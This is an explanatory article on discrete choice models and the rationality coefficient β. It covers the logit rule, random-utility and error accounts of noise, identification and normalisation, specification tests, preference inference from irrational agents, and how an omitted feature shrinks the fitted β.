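# Telling a wrong choice model from a noisy chooser: specification tests and the rationality coefficient

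## Choice models, noise and the rationality coefficient

A discrete choice model gives the probability that a person picks each option from a short list, such as bus or train, or one of two answers from a chatbot. Its utility function rates each option from features such as price and travel time, and its rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the highest-rated option. The economist Daniel McFadden devised a practical version for forecasting travel, and *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) is among his early papers on it. Machine-learning researchers now use the same formula to infer what people want from what they choose, for instance when they train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers.

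When an analyst fits such a model to someone's choices, β can come out low because the person chooses carelessly, or because the utility function leaves out something she cares about, even if she chooses with great care. *Impact of Attitude and Bounded Rationality on Collective Behavioral Transitions* (2026), a simulation study of how behaviour spreads through a population, adopts the first reading and treats agents with a smaller β as less rational. More observations will average out noise in a person's choices, but if the utility function is wrong, more observations of the same kind will only make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

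### The logit rule

The usual formula for the probability of choosing option a, with utility u(a), is

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on offer, including a. Economists call this the logit rule. In machine learning it goes by Boltzmann rule or softmax. With two options it depends only on the gap between their utilities: the better one has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). For a gap of 1 the rule gives these values.

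| β | Probability of the better option | Probability of the worse option | Worse choices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 7 |

Under this rule, mistakes become rarer as the utility gap between the options grows. At β = 1, a person facing a gap of 3 picks the better option 95% of the time, and one facing a gap of 0.1 does little better than a coin toss. β and utility enter the formula only as a product, so a value of β has no meaning until the analyst fixes the units of utility.

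The argument for exponentials starts from an assumption the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made in 1959, now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a compact version. Suppose the odds of a over b depend only on the difference in their utilities. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. Adding two utility differences must therefore multiply the corresponding odds, and the only increasing function that does this is an exponential. The coefficient in its exponent is β. With only two options, the condition does not narrow the choice of function, because any increasing function of the difference satisfies it.

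Pitis offers IIA as a rule for designing artificial agents, but it can fail badly as a description of people. McFadden (1976) gives an example in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. When a group is offered a bicycle or a pony, half choose the bicycle and half choose the pony. If a second bicycle that differs only in colour is added, presumably half still choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle. With three equally rated options, however, the logit rule predicts that a third will choose each. No value of β corrects this prediction, because β has no effect when all utilities are equal.

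### Tastes the analyst cannot see, or errors by the chooser

The same formula follows from two quite different accounts of why choices look random.

In the random utility account, the chooser makes no mistakes. Each option has a utility u plus a term ε that the analyst does not observe, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the ε terms are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, the choice probabilities are exactly logit, and β is the inverse of the distribution's scale. If the terms are normally distributed, the result is a similar model called probit.

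The unobserved term can vary within a person or between people. McFadden notes that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a group of people with fixed but different utility functions, each choosing once. A low β estimated from a group may therefore reflect differences in taste between people, even if each person chooses consistently. McFadden (2000) recalls in his Nobel lecture that traditional consumer theory attributed deviations from its predictions to errors in the data, not to unobserved factors within or across people.

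On the other account, the randomness is error. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied this idea to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their model, each player responds imperfectly to expected payoffs and assumes the others do too. With logit errors, play approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

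Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the errors from the cost of finding things out. A person begins with beliefs about what each option will pay. She may investigate further, at a price λ per unit of uncertainty removed, and then takes whichever option looks best. If the options looked alike before she began, her best strategy produces logit choices with β = 1/λ. Cheap information gives a high β. If some options looked better from the start, the rule becomes

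P(a) = p₀(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ p₀(b) exp(u(b)/λ),

where p₀(a) is the overall probability of choosing a before she investigates. This extra weight acts like a bonus added to the option's utility. An analyst who ignores it can mistake a prior belief for a taste.

Choice data from a single setting cannot show which account is right. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that, for one given set of prior beliefs, costly information can generate the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. Changing the menu can help. Matějka and McKay show that adding an option may make an inattentive chooser more likely to pick one of the existing options, which no random utility model allows.

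A choice model's assumptions about noise affect whether it can be tested. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that without further assumptions about the errors, McKelvey and Palfrey's approach can fit any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game, so no data could reject it. The logit form is much more restrictive, so data can reject it, but the fault may then lie in the assumed noise rather than the utility function. Matějka and McKay remark that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason for assuming that the noise follows an extreme value distribution.

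The name "rationality coefficient" also somewhat overstates what β measures. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, judge a person's rationality by whether her choices are consistent across menus. A politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to argue as a committed republican or a committed socialist fits a random utility model perfectly, but few people would call him rational. In experimental data on 26 people, Ok and Tserenjigmid found 4 who fit a random utility model but violated even the weakest probabilistic form of transitivity (if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a should usually beat c). Their ordering places someone who picks every option equally often among the most rational choosers, since a person indifferent between the options might behave that way. Under the logit rule, her β would be 0 unless the analyst's utility function assigned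 the options equal utility.

### Noise, a wrong utility function and systematic error

Three commuters each take the train on 73 mornings out of 100. A model based on travel time alone rates the train one unit above the bus every morning, so each commuter gets an estimated β of about 1.

Anna wants the fastest journey, as the model assumes, but is often half asleep. Her 27 bus rides fall on no particular kind of day. These rides are random noise, the model is correct, and β = 1 describes her well.

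Bea hates walking to the station in the rain. She took the train on all 73 dry mornings and the bus on all 27 wet ones. Bea is perfectly reliable, but the utility function is wrong because it leaves out the weather.

Carla also wants the fastest journey, but whenever the board shows a short delay, she overestimates it and takes the bus, which is still slower. She did this on 27 mornings. The utility function describes what she wants, but she makes a systematic error in deciding how to get it.

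The model is correctly specified only for Anna. For Bea and Carla it is misspecified, meaning that no parameter values make it equal to the process that produced the choices. In each of their records the deviations recur in the same situation, so an analyst who had noted the weather and the departure board could find them. To learn that Bea has a preference and Carla a bias, she would need evidence beyond the choices, such as whether Carla changes her mind when she sees the actual arrival times.

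Real cases mix the three. In an article for ACCESS Magazine, McFadden observes that people respond more strongly to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars, although both cost money. A model that adds up all costs would mispredict such drivers' choices in a predictable direction. He also recalls forecasting that BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet his team had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. These errors must largely have cancelled for the total to come out right, so an accurate overall forecast is poor evidence for the utility function behind it.

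The distinction matters just as much in training language models. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward function as uniform noise, while human judgements also contain biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". In their main experiments, biased answers beat correct ones three times out of four. A logit model with β = 1 fitted to such comparisons would rate the biased answer about 1.1 units higher (the natural logarithm of 3), and more data would not correct the error.

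Their remedy is to have a language model estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect bias, and to lower β for the suspect ones. This limits the damage, but it treats a suspected systematic error as noise instead of describing it. That is reasonable for learning a better reward function but does not help explain how people decide. The remedy also relies on the language model being able to recognise bias. They built their test data from questions with an intended unbiased answer, which most preference data lack.

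Learning produces another kind of recurring error. Someone new to a city takes slow routes at first and better ones later. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the Boltzmann rule models neither learning nor exploration, only an inability to optimise the true reward. The paper therefore assumes separately that the learner's estimates of the reward approach the truth over time. Fitting one constant β to the newcomer's whole record averages her early ignorance with her later skill.

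### Choices in sequence

Many choices have consequences for later ones. The standard description, a Markov decision process, has four ingredients. A state s is the situation the person is in. She takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. The long-run value of an action is

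Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state),

and the Boltzmann rule applies to Q in place of u: the probability of a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The value of the next state can assume either flawless or noisy choices from then on (hard or soft values). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the calculation backwards and infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

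When choices involve sequences of rewards, the analyst can make additional mistakes, such as assuming the wrong discount factor γ. Suppose one action pays 1 now, and another pays nothing now and 1.5 at the next step, with no other consequences. For a person with γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 1.35, and at β = 5 she waits about 85% of the time. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.5 values the delayed reward at only 0.75, so she appears to choose the worse action about 85% of the time. The best-fitting nonnegative β is then zero, which means the fitted model treats her choices as random even though she fairly reliably picks the action she values more.

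*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two accounts of randomness as they appear in econometrics and machine learning. (It writes β for the discount factor and σ for what is 1/β in the notation used above.) In a standard decision process one action is generally best in each state, yet different people in the same recorded state do different things. Econometricians assume that each person also sees something the analyst does not, and responds to it optimally. IRL researchers instead add a reward for randomness itself. Both assumptions give the same softmax probabilities, so the data cannot settle which is right, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness in their own behaviour for its own sake.

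### Null hypothesis, false alarm and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst provisionally accepts and checks against the data. In a specification test, the null hypothesis is that the model is correct. A model that leaves out weather implies that the commuters are equally likely to take the train on wet and dry mornings when travel times are the same. The analyst compares how often they take the train on wet and dry mornings, and rejects the model if the difference is larger than chance would readily explain.

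A false alarm is the rejection of a correct model. The analyst chooses the false-alarm rate for each test, commonly 5%. At that rate, someone who runs 20 independent tests on a correct model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Power is the probability that the test rejects a model that is wrong in a stated way. Say a commuter takes the train on 80% of dry mornings and 60% of wet ones. With 50 mornings of each kind, a standard comparison at the 5% level detects the difference a little under 60% of the time. With 20 of each, the figure is below 30%, so passing the test would be very weak evidence for a model that ignores the weather. Power also depends on which mornings the analyst compares. Comparing wet with dry mornings will not reveal a dislike of crowded trains unless trains are more crowded when it rains. McFadden's 1976 survey recommended using residuals, the gaps between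 observed choices and predicted probabilities, both to test for variables missing from the utility function and to test the logit form itself.

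## Working out what the data can identify

β and utility enter the logit rule only as a product, so multiplying every utility by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, a utility gap of ten units with β = 0.1 fits the commuters' 73 train rides in 100 just as well as a gap of one unit with β = 1.

Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same amount. The choices determine the difference βu(a) − βu(b), which equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b. To split these log odds into a rationality coefficient and a utility function, the analyst has to add a rule of her own.

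### Fixing the units of β

Suppose an analyst fits a logit model of journey choices and finds that ten extra minutes lower an option's βu by 0.4, while an extra dollar lowers it by 0.3. These estimates don't determine β until the analyst chooses a normalisation, which is a rule that fixes the size of the utility weights. Different normalisations give different values of β for the same people.

| Normalisation | Weight on ten minutes | Weight on a dollar | β |
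|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector has length 1 | −0.80 | −0.60 | 0.50 |
| Dollar weight fixed at −1 | −1.33 | −1 | 0.30 |
| Time weight fixed at −1 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.40 |

All three rows predict the same choices. With a unit-length weight vector, β measures overall sensitivity to the features in the model, and its value depends on the units the analyst uses. If she enters time in single minutes, its coefficient becomes 0.04 and β drops from 0.50 to 0.30. She can divide each feature by its spread in the sample, but then β will differ between samples just because fares vary more in one of them. Adding a third feature with a coefficient of 0.5, while the other two coefficients stay the same, raises β to 0.71 under the unit-length rule but leaves it at 0.30 under the dollar rule.

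Fixing one coefficient makes β easier to interpret. Under the dollar rule, β is how much the log odds change per dollar of difference between two options. The other weights become prices. These commuters would pay $1.33 to save ten minutes, or $8 an hour, regardless of β. But a rich commuter who barely notices a dollar gets a low β even if she chooses very carefully.

In an experiment, the analyst can pay people according to their choices and set utility equal to the payment. β is again a coefficient per dollar, but there are no weights to estimate. This works if participants care only about the money and value each extra dollar equally. If they dislike risk, for instance, the utility function is wrong and the estimate of β will reflect part of that error.

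Money payoffs can help even when the analyst does not know how people value them. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that a utility function can be unique in theory yet unrecoverable in practice, because a sequence of wrong functions can fit ever larger finite data sets without approaching the right one. For bets with money payoffs, they also assume that a person prefers a bet that pays more whatever happens. With enough suitable choices, an analyst can then recover the utility function in many standard models of choice under uncertainty. They extend the approach to people who make mistakes, as long as those people remain clearly more likely to choose the option they prefer.

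Units also matter when software estimates β and the weights together. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have a robot do this as a person demonstrates a task or pushes its arm. They interpret β as the robot's confidence that its model can explain the person, and "confidence" is a better name for it than "rationality". But doubling all the candidate cost functions would halve the β that fits the same pushes.

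### Comparing β between groups

Group A is the commuters above, with coefficients of 0.4 for ten minutes and 0.3 for a dollar (dropping the minus signs). Group B has coefficients of 0.2 and 0.15. Both are half of A's, so if the two groups share the same tastes, B's β is also half of A's.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed the standard test of whether two groups share the same tastes in 1993. The analyst first fits the model to each group separately. She then fits both groups together, with one set of weights and a free ratio between the two βs. With K coefficients, the separate fits use 2K parameters and the joint fit uses K + 1. If the shared weights are correct, twice the gap in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed choices) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The analyst rejects shared tastes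 if the gap is large. If it is small, she can refit the joint model with equal βs and test whether the ratio differs from 1, using one degree of freedom. The first test requires more than one coefficient, because a ratio can always match one number to another.

Group C has coefficients of 0.4 for ten minutes and 0.15 for a dollar. These are not proportional to A's, so the two groups have different tastes. C's β is half of A's under the dollar rule and equal to A's under the time rule. When tastes differ, which group is noisier depends on the rule chosen.

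Even proportional coefficients do not prove that B is more careless. Under the random utility account, features missing from the model, such as the chance of a seat, could instead matter twice as much to B. The test checks only whether the coefficients are proportional, so attributing B's lower β to error requires a separate assumption.

A similar dispute arises over differences between individuals. In a random-coefficients model, such as mixed logit, each person has her own coefficients and the analyst estimates how they vary across the population. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the argument that much of this variation is a pure scale effect, in which all of a person's coefficients rise or fall together because some people choose more randomly than others. The paper builds a model, G-MNL, with a separate term for scale and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets.

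Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, agree that people differ in scale but call attempts to separate it from taste misguided. Person n's coefficient on time is again a product, βₙ × wₙ, and the choices don't identify either factor separately. If people with a large time coefficient also tend to have a large money coefficient, they may have a high β, or people who care about time may also tend to care about money.

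Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, show that an ordinary mixed logit with freely correlated coefficients already allows for differences in scale, and that G-MNL is a restricted version of it. Any claim that a separate scale term improves fit should therefore rest on a comparison between G-MNL and that model, since a mixed logit with uncorrelated coefficients may fit worse merely because it is too rigid. Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, make the same point about flexibility and take the more promising approach of relating scale to how engaged people were with the survey. This adds evidence from outside the choices, though the analyst must still assume that engagement affects noise rather than taste.

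### Counting what a model rules out

A test can reject a model only if the model rules out some choice probabilities. The conditions that these probabilities must meet if the model is correct are called overidentifying restrictions. Their number is the number of choice probabilities that the data can identify minus the number of free parameters in the model.

With one menu of five cafés, the data give four independent probabilities, since the five must sum to 1. If the analyst gives each café its own utility, the model has four free parameters, because only differences in utility matter and β can be set to 1. Four parameters fit four probabilities exactly, so more choices from the same menu would make the estimates more precise but could not test the model.

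Comparing the five cafés in pairs gives ten probabilities. The model again has four free utilities, so it places six restrictions on those probabilities. Other designs and models give the following counts.

| Choices and model | Probabilities | Free parameters | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One menu of five, free utilities | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All ten pairs, free utilities | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| All ten pairs, utility from two shared features | 10 | 2 | 8 |
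| All ten pairs, known money payoffs | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| All ten pairs on wet and on dry days, same free utilities | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All 26 menus of two or more, free utilities | 49 | 4 | 45 |

The counts assume that each parameter has a distinct effect on choices. Two features that always rise and fall together count as one. Sequential choices need a separate count because a reward at one step affects the value of earlier actions.

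Each of the six restrictions for pairs requires log odds to add up. If people choose café a over b 73% of the time, and b over c 73% of the time, each comparison has log odds of about 1. The log odds of a over c must then be about 2, so people should choose a over c about 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of utilities and no value of β will fit all three numbers. A likelihood-ratio test can check all six restrictions together.

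Using a probit model instead of a logit would change the prediction only from 88% to 89%, and telling those apart would take thousands of comparisons. So although people usually suspect the logit formula first when the data don't fit, a large misfit must have another cause, such as a utility that changes with the alternative on offer, or noise that varies between pairs because some comparisons are harder.

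An analyst cannot tell from the number of restrictions which errors they will catch. Suppose café c has unusually friendly staff and the model leaves this out. If each café has its own free utility, the model assumes nothing about why people like c, so c's utility absorbs the friendliness and all six restrictions still hold. If utility depends only on price and distance, people will choose c more often than the model predicts, and the test may reject it.

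Adding parameters to a failing model leaves fewer restrictions to test, so a flexible model can pass because it rules out very little. Bobu and colleagues see this risk in giving their robot a richer set of candidate objectives. One of the objectives is then more likely to explain a person's corrections reasonably well even when the person wants something outside the set, and the robot will mistake the missing objective for slight noise. They expect that only a lot more human input can reveal the mistake.

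### When the decision procedure is unknown

This counting relies on assuming the logit rule or something like it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all her skill and biases. They also suppose that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

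Their first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Bea, who took the train on dry mornings and the bus on wet ones, might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. She might get a reward of 1 for doing what she does each morning, and always choose the action with the largest immediate reward. Or she might get a penalty of 1 for those same actions, and always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward.

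Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same choices. If Bea's rides fit someone who dislikes rain and plans competently, they also fit someone who loves rain and consistently plans against her own preferences. The logit rule has a small version of this problem, since (−β) × (−u) equals βu. Analysts exclude it by requiring β to be at least zero. This assumption about how people decide is surely right for nearly everyone, but the choices themselves cannot support it.

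Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out these three, absurd as they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any explanation contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three odd explanations of Bea add only a few instructions to that description, which puts them close to the minimum. Her mirror image, for example, adds two minus signs. The argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

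They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer. It would have to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgements may change. They present this part as a conjecture. In the reviews published by the NIPS conference (2018), one reviewer objected that the submitted version did not justify the assumption, then raised the score after reading their reply. The reviewer also thought the result without a simplicity rule added little to earlier work.

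The argument against relying on simplicity holds even if the conjecture is false. If the reasonable explanation were the shortest of all, its mirror image would be almost as short, so a preference for simplicity would barely distinguish what Bea wants from the exact opposite.

Another NIPS reviewer made the more practical objection that existing methods perform well enough, even though they do not guarantee finding the true reward. This objection holds for predicting Bea's next journey, because all the rival explanations make the same prediction. In a forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one of the pair compares them to two physical theories with identical predictions, whose relative probability no observation can change. The difference matters when someone acts on the inferred reward, for example by planning Bea's journeys for her. If the helper assumes nothing about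 her planner, then for any plan it follows, there is a reward function under which the plan's shortfall is at least half of the largest possible.

### Assumptions that restore the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about what people want or how well they choose, which an analyst cannot get from observation alone. They note that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

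One way forward is to study situations where the reward is hardly in doubt. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, which assumes that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can infer what a server believes about her chances from the direction of each serve. Rawat and Rust think the assumption about the reward is reasonable, although a player who saves her best serve for a later game would violate it.

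Econometricians often assume that they know the reward for one action in each situation, such as zero for staying at home. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly but recover the wrong rewards and mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. The method also assumes the softmax rule, so it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

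Watching people in more than one environment can also help identify the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that more environments need not help. Both claims are right because Cao and colleagues fix the decision rule in advance, while Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner.

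The analyst can instead assume that people choose sensibly in some situations and use those choices to interpret the rest. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and believe that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe that she is behind. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would normally distinguish the two explanations, but only if the analyst assumes that she plays sensibly when she knows his cards and wants the same thing when she doesn't.

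This approach suits Carla, the commuter who overestimates short delays. Suppose she can choose between train, bus and tram, and the analyst trusts her choices on mornings when the board shows true arrival times. Those mornings give two utility gaps relative to the bus, each multiplied by β. If a vague delay notice only makes her noisier, both gaps should shrink by the same factor on mornings when the board shows one, for journeys that take the same time. This gives one restriction, of the kind Swait and Louviere test between groups. If the train's gap shrinks and the tram's does not, the notice has affected her choices more systematically than noise would. With only two options, a change in β could explain any weakening of her preference, leaving no restriction to test.

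The assumption that a person chooses well in certain situations seems the easiest of these to defend, because the analyst can give reasons for trusting each situation. For example, Carla had the facts, the choice was simple, and she stood by it afterwards. The assumption fails when the situation changes what the person wants. An analyst who inferred Bea's preferences from her choices on dry mornings and applied them to wet ones would wrongly conclude that rain makes her irrational.

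### Irrational people behind rational-looking totals

Analysts often see only aggregate data, such as the share of diners who order each dish. If a random utility model fits these shares, analysts usually take this to mean that each diner follows a stable ranking of the dishes. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows that the model may fit just as well when no diner follows a stable ranking.

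In their example, half of the diners rank chicken above steak, half rank steak above chicken, and everybody ranks frogs' legs last. The shares are 50% chicken and 50% steak, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. The shares would be the same if half of the diners chose chicken when the only alternative was steak, but steak when frogs' legs were also on offer, and the other half did the reverse. No stable ranking can explain any of these people's choices, but their switches cancel out in the shares.

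A small change in the shares can break this cancellation. If 51% choose chicken from both menus, at least 2% of the diners must have a stable ranking. With three options, if one option's shares in the three menus that contain it (the full menu and two pairs) add up to more than 2, the excess is the smallest share of people who must choose that option every time. For chicken the sum is 0.51 + 0.51 + 1 = 2.02. When tastes are more varied, irrational choosers could account for more of the data. Caliari and Petri prove that if no single ranking belongs to more than a quarter of the population, people without any stable ranking could have produced all the shares.

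They also show that the logit model always leaves room for some irrational choosers. How much room depends heavily on β. For three options with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, their rule gives these limits.

| β | People who must have a stable ranking | People who could lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | at least 28% | up to 72% |
| 5 | at least 98.7% | up to 1.3% |

A high β in population data therefore gives some information about individuals, at least about this kind of inconsistency. A low β may reflect only differences in taste, but it is also compatible with a population in which hardly anybody is consistent. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to observe the same people across menus and see who switches when frogs' legs appear. A single switch might still be a slip, so each person should face each menu several times.

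## Estimating the coefficient and seeing how a wrong utility function lowers it

The commuters' β of about 1 came from matching a single probability to 73 train rides out of 100. When utility gaps differ from choice to choice, a single proportion isn't enough to estimate β, so analysts usually use maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable.

### Maximum likelihood

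The analyst starts by writing the log-likelihood. With two options, let d be the modelled utility gap between a and b, let y be 1 if the person chose a and 0 if she chose b, and let p be the logit probability of a. Summing over all the choices gives

L = Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Most software estimates the product βw for each feature, so she can normalise afterwards with one of the rules from the previous section.

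Then she maximises L. For given utilities, the best β satisfies Σ d(y − p) = 0, so the gaps between observed choices and predicted probabilities, each weighted by d, sum to zero. For the commuters, d was always 1, so p must equal 0.73, and β is ln(73/27), or 0.99. If utility is a weighted sum of features, L has a single peak and any standard routine will find it. Utility functions with a curvature parameter, such as risk aversion, can produce several peaks, so the analyst should start the search from several places. If someone always picks the option the model rates higher, L keeps rising with β and there is no finite estimate.

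Finally, she needs a standard error, which is usually 1/√J, where J = Σ d²p(1 − p) measures how sharply L curves at its peak. For the commuters' 100 rides, the standard error is 0.23, which gives a 95% interval for β of about 0.55 to 1.44.

This formula assumes the model is correct. Geyer's *5601 Notes* (2003) derives one for when it is wrong. The slope of L varies from sample to sample, and in a correct model its variance equals J. In a wrong model its variance can differ from J, so the analyst estimates it separately, as V = Σ d²(y − p)², and uses √V / J as the standard error. With several parameters, J and V become matrices and the variance of the estimates is J⁻¹VJ⁻¹, which is called the "sandwich estimator" because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹.

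This version of V assumes the choices are independent. Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood with an incorrect model*, warns that repeated observations of the same subjects need more care. For choice data, the usual solution is to add up d(y − p) within each person before squaring. Otherwise 50 people making 20 choices each would count as 1,000 independent observations. For sequential choices, the steps are the same, except that Q replaces u and must be calculated for every candidate reward function.

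### Bayesian estimates and people with few choices

A Bayesian analyst states in advance how plausible she finds each value of the weights w and of β, then updates on the choices:

posterior(w, β) ∝ P(choices | w, β) × prior(w) × prior(β).

The likelihood depends only on the product βw, so only the priors would distinguish between combinations with the same product. She should therefore fix the length of w, or one of its entries, before choosing a prior for β. A lognormal prior, under which ln β follows a normal distribution, keeps β positive. Markov chain Monte Carlo software then draws thousands of (w, β) pairs from the posterior. The joint draws are worth keeping because they show, for example, whether the data support either a high β with a small weight on comfort or a lower β with a larger weight.

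A hierarchical model is most useful when many people make only a few choices each. It gives each person n a separate βₙ and assumes that these values follow a common distribution, whose centre and spread the analyst estimates from everyone's choices together. Suppose β is lognormally distributed, with half the population above 1 and about two thirds between 0.6 and 1.65. Each person makes ten choices, each with a utility gap of 1.

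| Better option chosen | Maximum likelihood, that person alone | Hierarchical estimate (posterior median) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times out of 10 | 0 | about 0.7 |
| 10 times out of 10 | infinite | about 1.8 |

The hierarchical estimates are more believable, since ten choices provide little information about any one person. But they make people look more alike than they are, and someone whose ten choices are random will get a β well above 0. The population affects each person's estimate less as the number of choices per person grows.

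The analyst can also let the weights vary between people, but this raises the disputes about scale and taste described earlier. If she gives everyone the same weights, people with unusual tastes will appear noisy.

### When the utility function leaves something out

If the model is wrong, there may be no true β, but the estimate still generally converges as the data grow. Halbert White set out the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica* 50(1), 1982). The limit is the pseudo-true value, which maximises the average log-likelihood under the process that produced the data. Equivalently, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from that process, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. A Bayesian posterior usually concentrates on the same value, provided the prior does not rule it out.

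A wrong model fitted as closely as possible to the data may estimate some quantities correctly. When Breheny fits a symmetric bell curve to data from a skewed distribution, the fit recovers the mean and variance but not the skew, however many observations he adds. Similarly, a wrong choice model tends to recover the average choice rates but not the rationality coefficient, β.

A commuter who cares about speed and weather chooses each morning between a train and a bus. Let x be +1 when the train is faster and −1 when the bus is, and let z be +1 on dry mornings and −1 on wet ones, when she dislikes the walk to the station. All four combinations are equally common. The train's true utility minus the bus's is x + z, and her β is 3.

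| x | z | Utility difference | Probability of taking the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.9975 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.0025 |

An analyst who has no record of the weather fits a model with x alone. She sees the train chosen about 0.749 of the time when it is faster, the average of 0.9975 and 0.5, and 0.251 of the time when the bus is faster. A logit model with β = 1.09 reproduces both rates, since ln(0.749/0.251) = 1.09. This pseudo-true value is little more than a third of the real β.

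Suppose a second commuter ignores the weather and has a true β of 1.09. She also takes the train on 74.9% of mornings when it is faster and 25.1% of mornings when it is not. No statistic computed from x and these choice rates can distinguish the two commuters, even though the first nearly always takes the option she likes better when she has a preference, and the second takes the option she likes less a quarter of the time. The analyst needs a record of z or repeated choices in the same situation to tell them apart.

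With 1,000 mornings, the standard error for either commuter is about 0.07. With 100,000, it is 0.007, and the 95% interval for the first commuter runs from about 1.08 to 1.11. The sandwich formula gives the same standard errors here because the fitted probabilities match the choice rates at both values of x, which makes V equal to J in large samples.

A more reliable chooser loses a larger share of her β.

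| True β | Fitted β without z |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.09 |
| Never makes a mistake | 1.10 |

In the last row, she is indifferent when x and z disagree, so she is equally likely to pick either option. The estimate therefore cannot rise above ln 3, about 1.10, and once the true β exceeds 2 it is almost useless for measuring how reliable she is.

### Why independence does not help

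Omitting a feature that is unrelated to the included ones shrinks every coefficient in a logit model, whereas in a linear regression it only makes the residuals larger. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, explains why. The omitted feature becomes part of the noise and increases its variance, but a logit model fixes the noise variance at π²/3, about 3.29, because it cannot be estimated from the choices. The model can therefore represent noisier choices only by shrinking every coefficient.

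Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches gave an approximate size for this effect in 1985. In the notation used here, omitting z multiplies the remaining coefficients by

1 / √(1 + β²var(z) / 3.29),

where β is also the coefficient on z, as in the running example. With β = 3 and a variance of 1, the factor is 0.52, which would give a fitted β of 1.55. The actual value is 1.09. The formula accounts for the larger variance of the noise but not for its changed shape, and here z takes only two values, which makes the combined noise very unlike the logistic curve. If z instead followed a normal distribution with the same variance, the fitted β would be about 1.42.

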